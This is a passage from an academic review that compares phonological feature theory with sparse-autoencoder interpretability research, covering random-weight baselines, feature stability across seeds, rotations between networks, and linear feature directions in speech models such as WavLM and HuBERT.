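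His figures suggest, however, that irregular classes are not simply random. *The Sound Pattern of English* fails to describe 1,764 real classes and 5,597 random ones as single natural classes. Combinations of up to three natural classes cover 86 per cent of these real classes but only 57 per cent of the random ones. Part of the gap may come from class size, since Mielke matched the random classes in size to all his real classes, not just the irregular ones. The rest could mean that some irregular classes are really two natural classes, as nativists propose, or that their members sound alike, as Mielke proposes.

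### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Dictionary features are open to a similar objection, because a language model can find a plausible description for many different sets of passages. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether good descriptions require a network that has learned anything in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions had weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one was Pythia before training. As a control, they fed the trained models fresh random noise in place of each token, so that a token never had the same representation twice.

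A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were the ones that activate that feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance.

One possible explanation is that random networks preserve structure already present in text. Suppose that an input *x* combines a few out of many possible directions, so that *x* = *Dz*, where most of the strengths in *z* are zero. Multiplying by a table of random weights *W* gives

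*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*.

The directions have changed, but the strengths are the same, so an SAE could still recover the original features. Real layers also contain operations like ReLU, and Heap and colleagues' small simulations suggest that these preserve or even increase the sparsity. Heap and colleagues don't settle which effect matters more in Pythia.

In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia and Mamba, the best-matched features mostly responded to a single token. Two untrained networks would probably share many such features if they processed the same text. Wang and colleagues' baseline does not rule this out, because it used random SAEs on trained networks.

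Other results limit this objection. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores clearly separated trained one-layer networks from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for random versions of their smallest models. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more chess structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept need not be rare. They deny only that a high average description score proves that SAEs have found learned features in a trained network.

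*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing every interpretability finding against networks with random weights. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging demonstration in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper reports a similar problem with BERT, an earlier language model. Probes trained on any of BERT's layers told positive from negative film reviews far better than chance, but not significantly better than probes trained on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

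The result depends on which weights the researcher randomises. In a test of whether a small Pythia model represents the locations of places, the learned token representations alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so the model had learned something about location beyond what its token representations contained.

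### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version they fixed the directions, and in another they fixed the encoder weights, which largely determine what activates each entry. In a third, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on the same layer of Gemma, with the covariance-matched directions in the third row.

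| SAE | Variance explained | Detecting a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The detection test measures how accurately a probe can identify a property such as a text's sentiment or language from the single most useful entry, where guessing would score 0.50. The editing test replaces some of the strengths for a word like "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". An edit succeeds if it makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people there speak. Description scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with nearly random directions.

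Both tests allow a flexible choice of dictionary entries, much as unions allow a flexible choice of natural classes. The detection test uses the best of 73,728 entries, and the editing test trains a filter to choose which entries to replace. With so many available, some will suit the task even in a poor dictionary.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. Across two models and several layers, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 41 of the 60 comparisons of detection and editing, even though each comparison used only three seeds.

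The most successful baseline is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a new component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. It could therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was at right angles to its starting value, whereas random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the largest possible new component to 0.31, yet the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the detection score to 0.64. These tests are therefore a poor way to check whether an SAE has found the right directions, which supports Korznikov and colleagues' more modest conclusion that good scores do not guarantee a good dictionary.

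They also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, but the other three types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, while BatchTopK recovered only three.

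If SAEs on real networks behave similarly, agreement between dictionaries will be a biased measure of agreement between networks. Dictionaries could agree on common features and miss different rare ones even if the networks had the same features. The random starting values may add to the disagreement. In one SAE that Korznikov and colleagues followed, most directions had barely moved after 5 per cent of training, although the SAE already explained 80 per cent of the variance. It explained 86 per cent at the end.

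### Related languages and shared text

Ten languages with the same sound pattern are weaker evidence if they all inherited it from one ancestor. Mielke counted each class once per language, so a pattern in a large family could enter his survey many times. In several Pama-Nyungan languages of Australia, for example, certain nasals and laterals acquire a short stop at the beginning, so Diyari *kani* "frill-necked lizard" can become *kadni*. Specialists attribute the differences between languages to contact in one branch of the family and to separate innovations elsewhere.

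The Edoid languages of Nigeria, in which *l* and various other consonants become nasal before nasal vowels, pose the same problem. The pattern occurs in all four branches of the family, so Mielke infers that it either spread through contact or arose at least four times. The nine languages he compares may therefore represent nine independent events, four, or only one. How these languages are counted also affects the evidence on whether *l* is a continuant. The Edoid classes generally require laterals to be [+continuant] and the Pama-Nyungan classes require them to be [−continuant], so either family could shift the totals by several classes.

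Statisticians estimate the cost of such overlap with a simple formula. If *n* languages belong to families of *m* languages each, and members of a family resemble each other with a correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

unrelated languages. Mielke's survey has 549 languages in 51 families, or about 11 per family. If ρ were 0.5, they would be worth about 93 unrelated languages. The true value differs from pattern to pattern, and unequal family sizes make the loss greater.

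Inheritance weakens Mielke's counts more than it weakens his argument from related languages. The common core of nasalising consonants in the Edoid languages may come from a single event, but the differences between the languages still show that speakers changed the class. In two of the nine languages, Eruwa and Edo, Mielke needs a union of two natural classes to describe the resulting class.

Language models similarly share a common source in their training text, since even models from different companies learn largely from the web. Two networks might share a feature for an abbreviated journal name only because the same articles appeared in both training sets. Zhou and colleagues largely avoided this overlap by using models each trained on a single language, but they compared whole layers rather than individual features.

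The test inputs can also be related to each other. Gröger and colleagues note that their shuffling method assumes interchangeable inputs, and that grouped inputs require restricted shuffling. For example, if half the test sentences were about football and half about cooking, two networks could score well above chance just by separating the topics. Shuffling only within each topic would show whether the networks also agree about sentences on the same topic.

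### Samples that could settle the question

A better phonological sample would include one language from each family, chosen from different regions to limit borrowing, with the draw repeated many times. Where the history is well known, researchers could count separate innovations instead of languages. They should also compare each real class with other sets of sounds that are just as phonetically similar. If one fixed list of features still distinguished the real classes across families, phonetic similarity alone could not explain them, and the case for a shared list would be much stronger. If the list did no better than similarity, it would not help explain which classes occur.

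For neural networks, researchers could train several networks on text from different sources, with no documents in common, then train an SAE on each from a different seed. They could compare how often the features match with two baselines, one from untrained networks given the same test inputs and one from random dictionaries with the activations' covariance. They would need to count single-token features separately. If the more complex features matched well above both baselines, and nearly as often as in networks trained on the same text, neither chance nor shared documents could explain their recurrence. If they matched no better than features from untrained networks, the agreement would not be evidence that the trained networks had learned the same features.

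## Whether to compare single features or the space they span

Counting matches requires a rule for when two features are the same. Most researchers compare features one at a time, but two sets of features can make all the same distinctions without sharing any features. The alternative is to compare everything each set can express. For a dictionary, this is the subspace its entries span, meaning all the directions that combining them can produce.

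### Three pairs of places

Labial consonants such as *p* and *m* are made with the lips, coronals such as *t* and *n* with the front of the tongue, and dorsals such as *k* and *g* with the back of the tongue. Two binary features can distinguish these three places of articulation. Each feature groups two places against the third. There are three possible pairs, so two features always leave one pair ungrouped.

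Mielke searched his survey for classes that include two of the places and exclude the third. He ignored cases with another explanation, such as a class of *m* and *n* in a language with no other nasals.

| Places that behave alike | *Preliminaries* | *The Sound Pattern of English* | Unified Feature Theory | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labials and coronals | [diffuse] | [+anterior] | none | 127 |
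| Coronals and dorsals | none | none | [lingual], in some versions | 132 |
| Labials and dorsals | [grave] | [−coronal] | none | 101 |

All three pairs are common, yet each theory predicts only one or two of them. Unified Feature Theory can't easily add the others, because it arranges its features in a tree where each feature belongs to only one group. A group for labials and dorsals would therefore have to replace [lingual].

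Even the predicted pairs don't fit perfectly. Among coronals, [+anterior] covers only those made at or near the teeth, but 48 of the 127 classes of labials and coronals also include coronals made further back. Mielke concludes that each theory is right about the groupings it includes and wrong about those it excludes.

A nativist could instead give each of [labial], [coronal] and [dorsal] a plus and a minus value. [−dorsal] would then cover labials and coronals, and the other two minus values would cover the other pairs. But this system could describe every grouping of the three places, so it would no longer predict which ones occur.

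Some consonants combine two places of articulation. In Gwari, a language of Nigeria, *p*, *b*, *k* and *g* may be pronounced with rounded lips before back rounded vowels, so *gò* "to receive" can become *gwò*. The consonants *kp* and *gb*, made with the lips and the back of the tongue together, don't change. If *gb* is simply both labial and dorsal, a rule for labials and dorsals should include it. Mielke found 19 classes in 13 languages that leave out *kp* and *gb* in this way, though some may do so only because these consonants rarely occur in the relevant position. The Gwari consonants resemble *b* in the larger dictionary for the invented speech network, where *b* has its own entry and no longer activates the voicing entry.

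### Four feature systems for seven vowels

Phonologists usually start with features and ask which classes they describe. Mayer and Daland, in *A method for projecting features from observed sets of phonological classes*, start with the classes and derive the features. Their invented example has the vowels *i*, *y*, *u*, *e*, *ø*, *o* and *a*, where *y* is the vowel of French *tu* and *ø* that of French *peu*. The learner has already identified four classes:

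- non-low: *i*, *y*, *u*, *e*, *ø*, *o*
- high: *i*, *y*, *u*
- front: *i*, *y*, *e*, *ø*
- round: *y*, *u*, *ø*, *o*

The features must also identify each vowel individually.

Any features that can describe the high vowels and the front vowels can also describe their overlap, *i* and *y*, so an overlap never needs a feature of its own. Only *y* is high, front and round, so those three features identify it. But *e* is front and neither high nor round, so it needs another feature unless the system has minus values.

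Mayer and Daland give four algorithms, which differ in how they assign minus values.

| When a feature has a minus value | Features | Extra classes |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 0 |
| When the learner has also identified the opposite class | 9 | 0 |
| Always, for the other members of the next larger class | 4 | 5 |
| Always, for all other sounds | 4 | 10 |

The extra classes are those the features can describe besides the original classes and their overlaps. Without minus values, the learner needs [non-low], [high], [front], [round] and a separate feature for every vowel except *y*. The second algorithm combines the features for the non-low vowels and for *a* into one two-valued feature, [low]. The third and fourth algorithms need only [low], [high], [front] and [round], but they assume classes the learner has not observed. In the third, [−round] covers the unrounded non-low vowels, *i*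 and *e*, and in the fourth it also covers *a*.

Comparing these systems feature by feature would be misleading. The first two have different numbers of features but describe the same classes, so we couldn't use any class to tell which is right. The last two have features with the same names but make different predictions, since *a*, *i* and *e* form a class only in the fourth. Two feature systems are equivalent for this purpose if they describe the same classes.

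Feature systems that define the same classes can still differ in other ways. Mayer and Daland note that a two-valued feature allows one vowel harmony rule where two single-valued features would need two nearly identical rules. A linguist's preference for the simpler grammar would not be evidence that speakers have it.

Mayer and Daland's method assumes that the learner has already divided speech into sounds and found the classes. From these, it determines which sounds lack a value for a feature, whereas in Dresher's hierarchy this depends on an order of features that the analyst has to work out.

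### Four directions in one space

The same ambiguity can arise in a neural network. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and one dictionary has an entry for each:

A₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0), A₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0), A₃ = (0, 0, 1, 0), A₄ = (0, 0, 0, 1)

A second dictionary mixes the neurons equally:

B₁ = (½, ½, ½, ½), B₂ = (½, ½, −½, −½), B₃ = (½, −½, ½, −½), B₄ = (½, −½, −½, ½)

The entries of each dictionary are at right angles to one another. The cosine between any A and any B is ½ or −½, so no pair reaches a matching threshold of 0.7. Yet both dictionaries span the whole four-dimensional space, so each entry in one is a combination of entries in the other. For example, A₁ is half the sum of the four B entries.

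A sparsity penalty can lead training to favour one dictionary if most of the network's activations lie along that dictionary's entries. The first dictionary reconstructs the activation (2, 0, 0, 0) with a single strength of 2, for a penalty of 2λ. The second needs a strength of 1 on all four entries, for a penalty of 4λ. For the activation (1, 1, 1, 1), the penalties are reversed.

For other inputs, such as (3, 1, 1, 1), neither dictionary is better. The strengths are 3, 1, 1 and 1 in both, so both have a penalty of 6λ. If the activations are spread evenly in all directions, rotating the whole dictionary leaves its average loss unchanged. The random starting values then determine which directions the SAE learns, because the activations fit many dictionaries equally well, much as the inventory /i a u/ alone fits several of Dresher's analyses.

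The type of SAE matters too. A TopK SAE that allows four active entries has no penalty for using all four, so it can reconstruct (2, 0, 0, 0) equally well with either dictionary.

### Unstable features in stable subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this happens in real SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with a dictionary of 16,384 entries, on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the random starting values. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The feature's stability is that count divided by 95, so a feature that reappears in 76 of the other SAEs has a stability of 0.8.

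About 52 per cent of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the SAEs. About 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. The average stability was 0.75. This is much higher than the 30 per cent overlap Paulo and Belrose found in Llama, but the network here was smaller and the dictionary was an eighth of the size.

Unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and more often responded to spelling. Among features with accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in the descriptions of 39 per cent of unstable features and 11 per cent of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in the descriptions of 4 per cent of unstable features and 32 per cent of stable ones. One unstable feature responded to "Tro" at the start of words, while one stable feature responded to "so as to" and similar expressions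 of purpose.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing stable features from the reconstruction did much more damage than removing unstable ones, both to the reconstruction itself and to GPT-2's predictions. This was true even though they removed four times as many unstable features, which more than made up for the difference in how often the two kinds were active.

The unstable features were more consistent as a group than individually. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features accounted for almost as much of the variation among another SAE's unstable features as that SAE's own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable features by their directions worked about equally well on another's. Different seeds therefore seem to divide the same region of activation space in different ways.

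This region is fairly large. By a measure that allows for some dimensions being used more than others, the unstable features used about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable features. Even two random subspaces of 475 dimensions would overlap by about 62 per cent, and SAEs trained on the same activations also tend to favour the directions in which those activations vary most. The classifier is better evidence than the overlap alone, because it distinguishes unstable features from others in the same dictionary.

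Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared subspace could cause instability by making artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They let 80 of the features point in any direction but confined the other 20 to a single plane. Each input was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 unrestricted features almost perfectly. The features they learned in the plane had a stability of only about 0.25 and matched the true ones poorly, although the plane itself was much more consistent across SAEs.

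The 20 features in the plane were still real, since Gerasimov and colleagues had put them there. The researchers could partly recover these features by selecting inputs with exactly one active unstable feature, subtracting the stable features' contributions and grouping the remainders, but they had to know that there were 20 features to find. An unstable dictionary therefore doesn't prove that a network has no definite features within the subspace, because the SAE may have missed them.

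The type of SAE affected stability much as the four-direction example suggests. Raising the number of active entries in a TopK SAE from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable features from 5 to 12 per cent. In an SAE with a sparsity penalty on total strength, only 0.3 per cent of features were unstable, but that SAE explained 83 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

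In a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but many features still received high description scores. Stable features are therefore better evidence of something the network has learned than features that are easy to describe.

### Different networks and random rotations

Separately trained networks can have similar features in different directions. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Michael Lan and colleagues propose that the networks' feature dictionaries are still arranged similarly. They pair the features whose activations correlate most strongly, then measure the distances between features within each dictionary and check whether features that are close together in one have counterparts that are close together in the other. Rotating a dictionary does not change these distances.

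Lan and colleagues found high similarity between the middle layers of several pairs of language models, including models of different sizes. Groups of features for particular subjects, such as emotions, also had similar arrangements. The scores were higher than for random pairings of the same features, but they cover only what was left after Lan and colleagues removed punctuation features and pairs with no keyword in common, partly because such pairs lowered the scores.

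Two dictionaries can have similar arrangements even when their individual features don't correspond. The A and B dictionaries each consist of four directions at right angles, so you can't tell from distances which A belongs with which B. Lan and colleagues' conclusions about single features therefore depend on first pairing the features by their activations.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested the role of rotation more directly, using nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds. An SAE trained on one copy usually failed on the others. In the middle and later layers, it reconstructed their activations less accurately than always predicting the average would. McCann then used a batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned two copies' activations. After this rotation, the same SAE explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance.

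The rotations looked random. The squared distance between a rotation R and no rotation, I, is

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

where d is the number of dimensions and tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries, which is close to zero for a random rotation. With 512 dimensions, the expected distance is √1,024 = 32. The measured average was 31.99. Networks that start from unrelated random weights have no reason to use the same coordinates, so this is plausible.

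McCann's forum post *Features of SAEs are universal* claims more than these results support. An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features in them. In a smaller network that McCann also studied, rotation raised the explained variance to about 98 or 99 per cent, but the SAE explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance even in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Aligning the directions of greatest variation could therefore account for most of the improvement.

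Comparing the strengths of individual features is a better test. In Pythia, their average correlation between copies rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, depending on the layer. Rotation makes the features much more similar, but many still respond to different text.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Even before rotation, the directions in separately trained dictionaries had an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 in the intermediate layers, while chance would give at most about 0.18 for dictionaries of this size. McCann attributes the failed reconstructions to the encoders, but a random rotation of the network's activations should change the decoder directions too. The SAEs might have started from the same random directions and moved little during training, in which case the high cosines would not be evidence about the networks.

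The failed reconstructions are a problem for comparisons of raw directions between networks. McCann presents them as a problem for earlier research on universality, but Bricken and colleagues and Wang and colleagues had matched features by their activations, which don't depend on the coordinates.

### Removing a feature and its match

Two features can point in similar directions and still affect the network differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in the image networks DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings and paired their features by direction. The test removes a feature's contribution from one layer and records the change in the network's final output, δ. It then does the same with the matched feature, which gives a change δ′. The error, summed over many images, is

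error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passes if its error is at most 0.25. A match whose effect has the right direction but half the right size would just pass.

Between 12 and 70 per cent of the matched pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the dictionary. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random directions. Many individual features therefore have the same effect in dictionaries from different seeds, but in some settings most do not.

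The result usually depended on what the two features added to the layer itself. For that layer, the error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' strengths across all positions in the images, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Applying the same limit of 0.25 to this error predicted the outcome of the full test incorrectly for at most 1.3 per cent of pairs in the first round of scoring.

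For any c and ρ, the smallest possible error is 1 − c²ρ². At the usual threshold, a cosine of 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, even if the two features are active at exactly the same positions. Paulo and Belrose's threshold can therefore identify related features, but it doesn't guarantee that an analyst could substitute one for the other.

Two dictionaries can fail Li's test even if they span the same space. If the activation is (2, 0, 0, 0), removing A₁ leaves nothing, while removing B₁ leaves (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Removing all the entries of either dictionary has the same effect. Li's test shows whether single features are interchangeable, so a test of subspaces would have to remove whole groups of features.

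### Neurons as preferred directions

Some parts of a network have preferred directions. In a transformer, each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream, which Gerasimov and colleagues and McCann both studied. But rotating it need not change what the network computes, as long as the weights that read from it and write to it change to match.

Rotating the activations of the neurons inside a layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) in this way can change the computation, because the MLP applies an operation like ReLU to each activation separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating that back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The directions of the individual neurons therefore matter to the computation, although the neurons can be reordered without affecting it.

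Neurons may be more useful than researchers thought. Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed too hard to interpret, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE entries, and used them to trace circuits. It is also possible that most neurons have a single main function, or that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Either would make neurons easier to interpret than researchers had assumed.

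Neurons avoid the problem that Paulo and Belrose found, because an analyst can read them from the network without training an SAE. Their directions also have a role in the computation that doesn't depend on a sparsity penalty. This makes them good candidates for the units of a single network. But a concept may still involve many neurons, and a neuron that contributes one concept at a time could contribute different ones in different texts.

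The preferred directions may also differ from one network to another. Gurnee and colleagues found that few neurons recurred even across language models that differed only in their seeds, and Bricken and colleagues found better matches among dictionary features than among neurons. If neurons are the right units, most of them may be specific to one network, even where several networks represent the same information.

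### Testing for preferred features

In phonology, the most direct test would use classes that one feature system can describe and another can't. Mayer and Daland give the example of [nasal]. If [nasal] has a minus value for all other sounds, learners should be able to treat all non-nasal sounds as one class. Researchers could teach people an artificial language in which only non-nasal sounds undergo some change, leaving a few of those sounds out of the training. If people extended the change to the omitted sounds more readily than they did with an equally complex pattern that lacked such a class, this would support the minus value. The test couldn't distinguish between systems that describe the same classes.

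Researchers could take a subspace that recurs across SAE seeds and change a network's activations by the same amount in many directions within it. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(x − 1), where x is the first activation in the four-direction example. A change of length 2 along A₁ gives (2, 0, 0, 0), and the neuron outputs 1. The same change along B₁ gives (1, 1, 1, 1), and the neuron outputs 0. The neuron therefore responds differently to the two directions, even though the two dictionaries give no reason to prefer one over the other.

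If the network's output were much more sensitive to a few directions in the subspace than to the rest, those directions would be good candidates for its features, whether or not any SAE had found them. Researchers could then align the activations of separately trained networks by a rotation and look for the same directions in each. If the output were about equally sensitive to every direction in the subspace, researchers would have little reason to prefer one set of features within it, and it would be better to compare whole subspaces.

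## What networks trained on speech show about where features come from

Researchers can agree on when two features are the same and still disagree about whether they recur because of the learner, the data or the analyst's method. They can study this question in speech using self-supervised models, which are networks trained on unlabelled recordings to predict hidden parts of the signal. These models start with random weights and no list of phonemes or features. If something like [voice] still forms inside them, a learner can acquire it without having it in advance.

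### Arithmetic with speech sounds

In the invented speech network, *d* has the activations (3, 0), *t* has (0, 0) and *p* has (0, 4). Subtracting *t* from *d* leaves the voicing, and adding that to *p* gives

(3, 0) − (0, 0) + (0, 4) = (3, 4),

which is exactly *b*. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested whether the equation [b] = [d] − [t] + [p] also holds in real speech networks. (They are a different group from the developers of ConSDL.)

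Choi and colleagues took their features from PanPhon, a table that marks each speech sound as plus, minus or zero for 21 features. *PWESuite* (2023) traces these features back to *The Sound Pattern of English*. Four sounds form an analogy if the first differs from the second in exactly the same features as the third differs from the fourth. The team found 236 such sets in English recordings and 468 in recordings of 95 other languages. Together the sets cover 19 of the 21 features.

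No two recordings of *b* are identical, so the equation can hold only approximately. An analogy counted as a success if

cos(*b*, a different sound) < cos(*b*, *d* − *t* + *p*) < cos(*b*, another *b*).

The cosines are averages over many random samples, and their 99 per cent confidence intervals were not allowed to overlap. The calculated *b* therefore had to be more similar to a real *b* than other sounds are, but less similar than a second real *b* is.

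Choi and colleagues tested HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, three networks trained on English. They compared these with mel spectrograms, which record the energy in each frequency band, and mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which summarise the shape of the spectrum. Both are standard descriptions of sound that involve no training.

| Representation | Successful analogies, English | Successful analogies, 95 other languages |
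|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCCs | 19% | 19% |
| MFCCs, with each sound cut out first | 67% | 50% |
| Mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

About two thirds of the analogies from the other languages contain at least one sound that English lacks. WavLM's score hardly changes, so its directions extend to sounds outside its training language, but HuBERT's score falls by half. The two models have similar training tasks, but WavLM trains on more varied recordings and also learns to remove noise. Choi and colleagues can't tell which difference matters.

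The two MFCC results differ because Choi and colleagues cut the recordings at different stages. They normally processed a whole utterance and then cut out each sound. When they cut the recording first, the MFCC score rose above wav2vec 2.0's on both sets of recordings and above HuBERT's on the other languages. Much of the regularity is therefore in the sound wave, where any learner could find it. However, the MFCCs succeeded by very small margins, because nearly all MFCC cosines are close to 1.

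The criterion for success is also lenient. An analogy might succeed even if adding *d* − *t* contributed little, because *p* alone probably resembles *b* more than a randomly chosen sound does. A second test avoids this problem by checking whether matching differences, such as *d* − *t* and *b* − *p*, point in more similar directions than mismatched ones. The networks again did better than the spectral descriptions.

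### Turning a feature up and down

Choi and colleagues then changed the sounds themselves. To find WavLM's voicing direction, they subtracted the average activations for voiceless consonants from the average for voiced ones. They added a multiple λ of this direction to the activations for one consonant in an utterance:

new activations = old activations + λ × voicing direction

A vocoder, a separate network that turns activations back into sound, then produced the altered recording. The researchers repeated this for eight features, with values of λ between −5 and 5, and measured an acoustic property that each feature should affect. For all eight, that property changed in the expected direction.

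Adding the voicing direction to *b* made voicing start earlier, and subtracting it made voicing start later. Adding the stridency direction to *b* introduced high-frequency noise and removed the burst that ends a stop. Adding the rounding direction to the vowel of "see" lowered its resonances, as rounding the lips does. English doesn't have this rounded vowel, which French has in *tu*, so WavLM's English training data contained no examples of it.

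The effects grew gradually with λ, and Choi and colleagues suggest that phonological features may be continuous. But phonologists who use two-valued features already expect pronunciation to vary by degrees, and the Turkish devoicing rule can still have only two outcomes. Because the experiment altered the activations after WavLM's last layer, it shows that the vocoder can use the voicing direction to produce voicing, but not that any computation inside WavLM depends on it.

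### Features supplied by the linguist

Researchers found all these directions by looking for features already listed in a linguist's table. Choi and colleagues looked for voicing because PanPhon has a column for it. Their results show that the network contains directions corresponding to those features, but not that it divides up speech using those features.

For example, PanPhon could describe the place contrast among *p*, *b*, *t* and *d* with either [labial] or [coronal], and the same equation would follow. The directions also depend on which sounds the analyst averages. A voicing direction calculated from a single pair, such as *b* and *p*, typically has a cosine of only about 0.5 with the one calculated from all consonants, which is below Paulo and Belrose's threshold for a match. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one feature system and may have found consistent phonetic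 differences rather than the features that define natural classes.

Breiss and Gauthier (2025), in *Do speech models use phonological features?*, compared several feature systems with the activations of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. They used canonical correlation, which finds the combination of features and the combination of activations that correlate most strongly. The systems fitted the activations about equally well but made different kinds of errors on new data. Part of the similarity in fit may come from the method, because canonical correlation gives the same score to any two systems whose features are linear combinations of each other, as with the two four-direction dictionaries that span the same space. The errors on new data are therefore a more promising way to choose between systems.

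A single phonological feature may also correspond to several directions. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, found that a single frame, which represents 20 milliseconds of speech, contains information about the previous and next sounds as well as the current one. The direction for "this sound is voiced" is nearly at right angles to the one for "the previous sound is voiced". Anyone comparing directions would count these as different features, whereas a phonologist would use [voice] for both and state the position in the rule.

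What a network represents also depends on its task. The English plural ending is *z* in *dogs*, *s* in *cats* and *iz* in *dishes*, and the same three forms appear on verbs. In *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025) did arithmetic with representations of whole words, such as *shirts* − *shirt* + *cheese* = *cheeses*. They tested wav2vec 2.0 and a version with an added projection trained to bring recordings of the same word together and separate different words.

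In the word-recognition version, the direction from a noun to its plural also worked for verbs such as *own* and *owns*, and for pairs like *though* and *those*, which only look like a word and its inflected form. It worked across all three forms of the ending. Applied to *bay*, it usually led to *bays* and not to *base*, whose final *s* sound breaks the pattern. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the direction tracks a regularity linking many pairs of words, not a speech sound or a grammatical category.

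This conclusion applies to the added projection. Wav2vec 2.0 itself remained sensitive to the particular sound and to whether the ending was a real inflection. When Gauthier and colleagues tested pairs like *though* and *those* instead of real plurals, the correct answer's average rank among 334,008 recorded words fell from 6.7 to 76. In the word-recognition version, it fell only from 1 to 8.4. A phonologist might also find the shared direction familiar, because it represents three endings in the same way, much as phonologists derive *z*, *s* and *iz* from a single underlying /z/.

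### Dictionaries trained without a feature table

With SAEs, researchers don't have to choose the features in advance. *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Parra, 2025) trained an SAE with 4,096 entries on the last layer of a large version of HuBERT. Among the ten entries whose strength varied most, four responded most strongly to affricates, such as the first sound of "church". Others responded more to stops than to vowels, and three were active for every category of sound. Parra describes the network as trained without labels, but the name of the version used indicates that it was fine-tuned for speech recognition, so written transcripts may have influenced the SAE's entries.

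Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained SAEs with 6,144 entries on every layer of HuBERT and Whisper. To match two entries, they divided the number of times both were active by the number of times at least one was. They report that over half of the features recur across seeds, but for HuBERT this is true in only two of the five layers they list.

| HuBERT layer | Entries that recur with another seed | Entries that recur in Whisper |
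|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 (7%) | 50 (1%) |
| 4 | 1,768 (29%) | 95 (2%) |
| 7 | 2,930 (48%) | 65 (1%) |
| 10 | 4,295 (70%) | 125 (2%) |
| 12 | 3,164 (51%) | 180 (3%) |

HuBERT and Whisper have almost no features in common by this measure, which shows that two networks can both process speech well without having the same dictionary features. Aparin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the networks were trained. HuBERT predicts hidden parts of English recordings, while Whisper learns from transcripts in many languages. The networks also differ in architecture, so the comparison can't show which of these differences matters.

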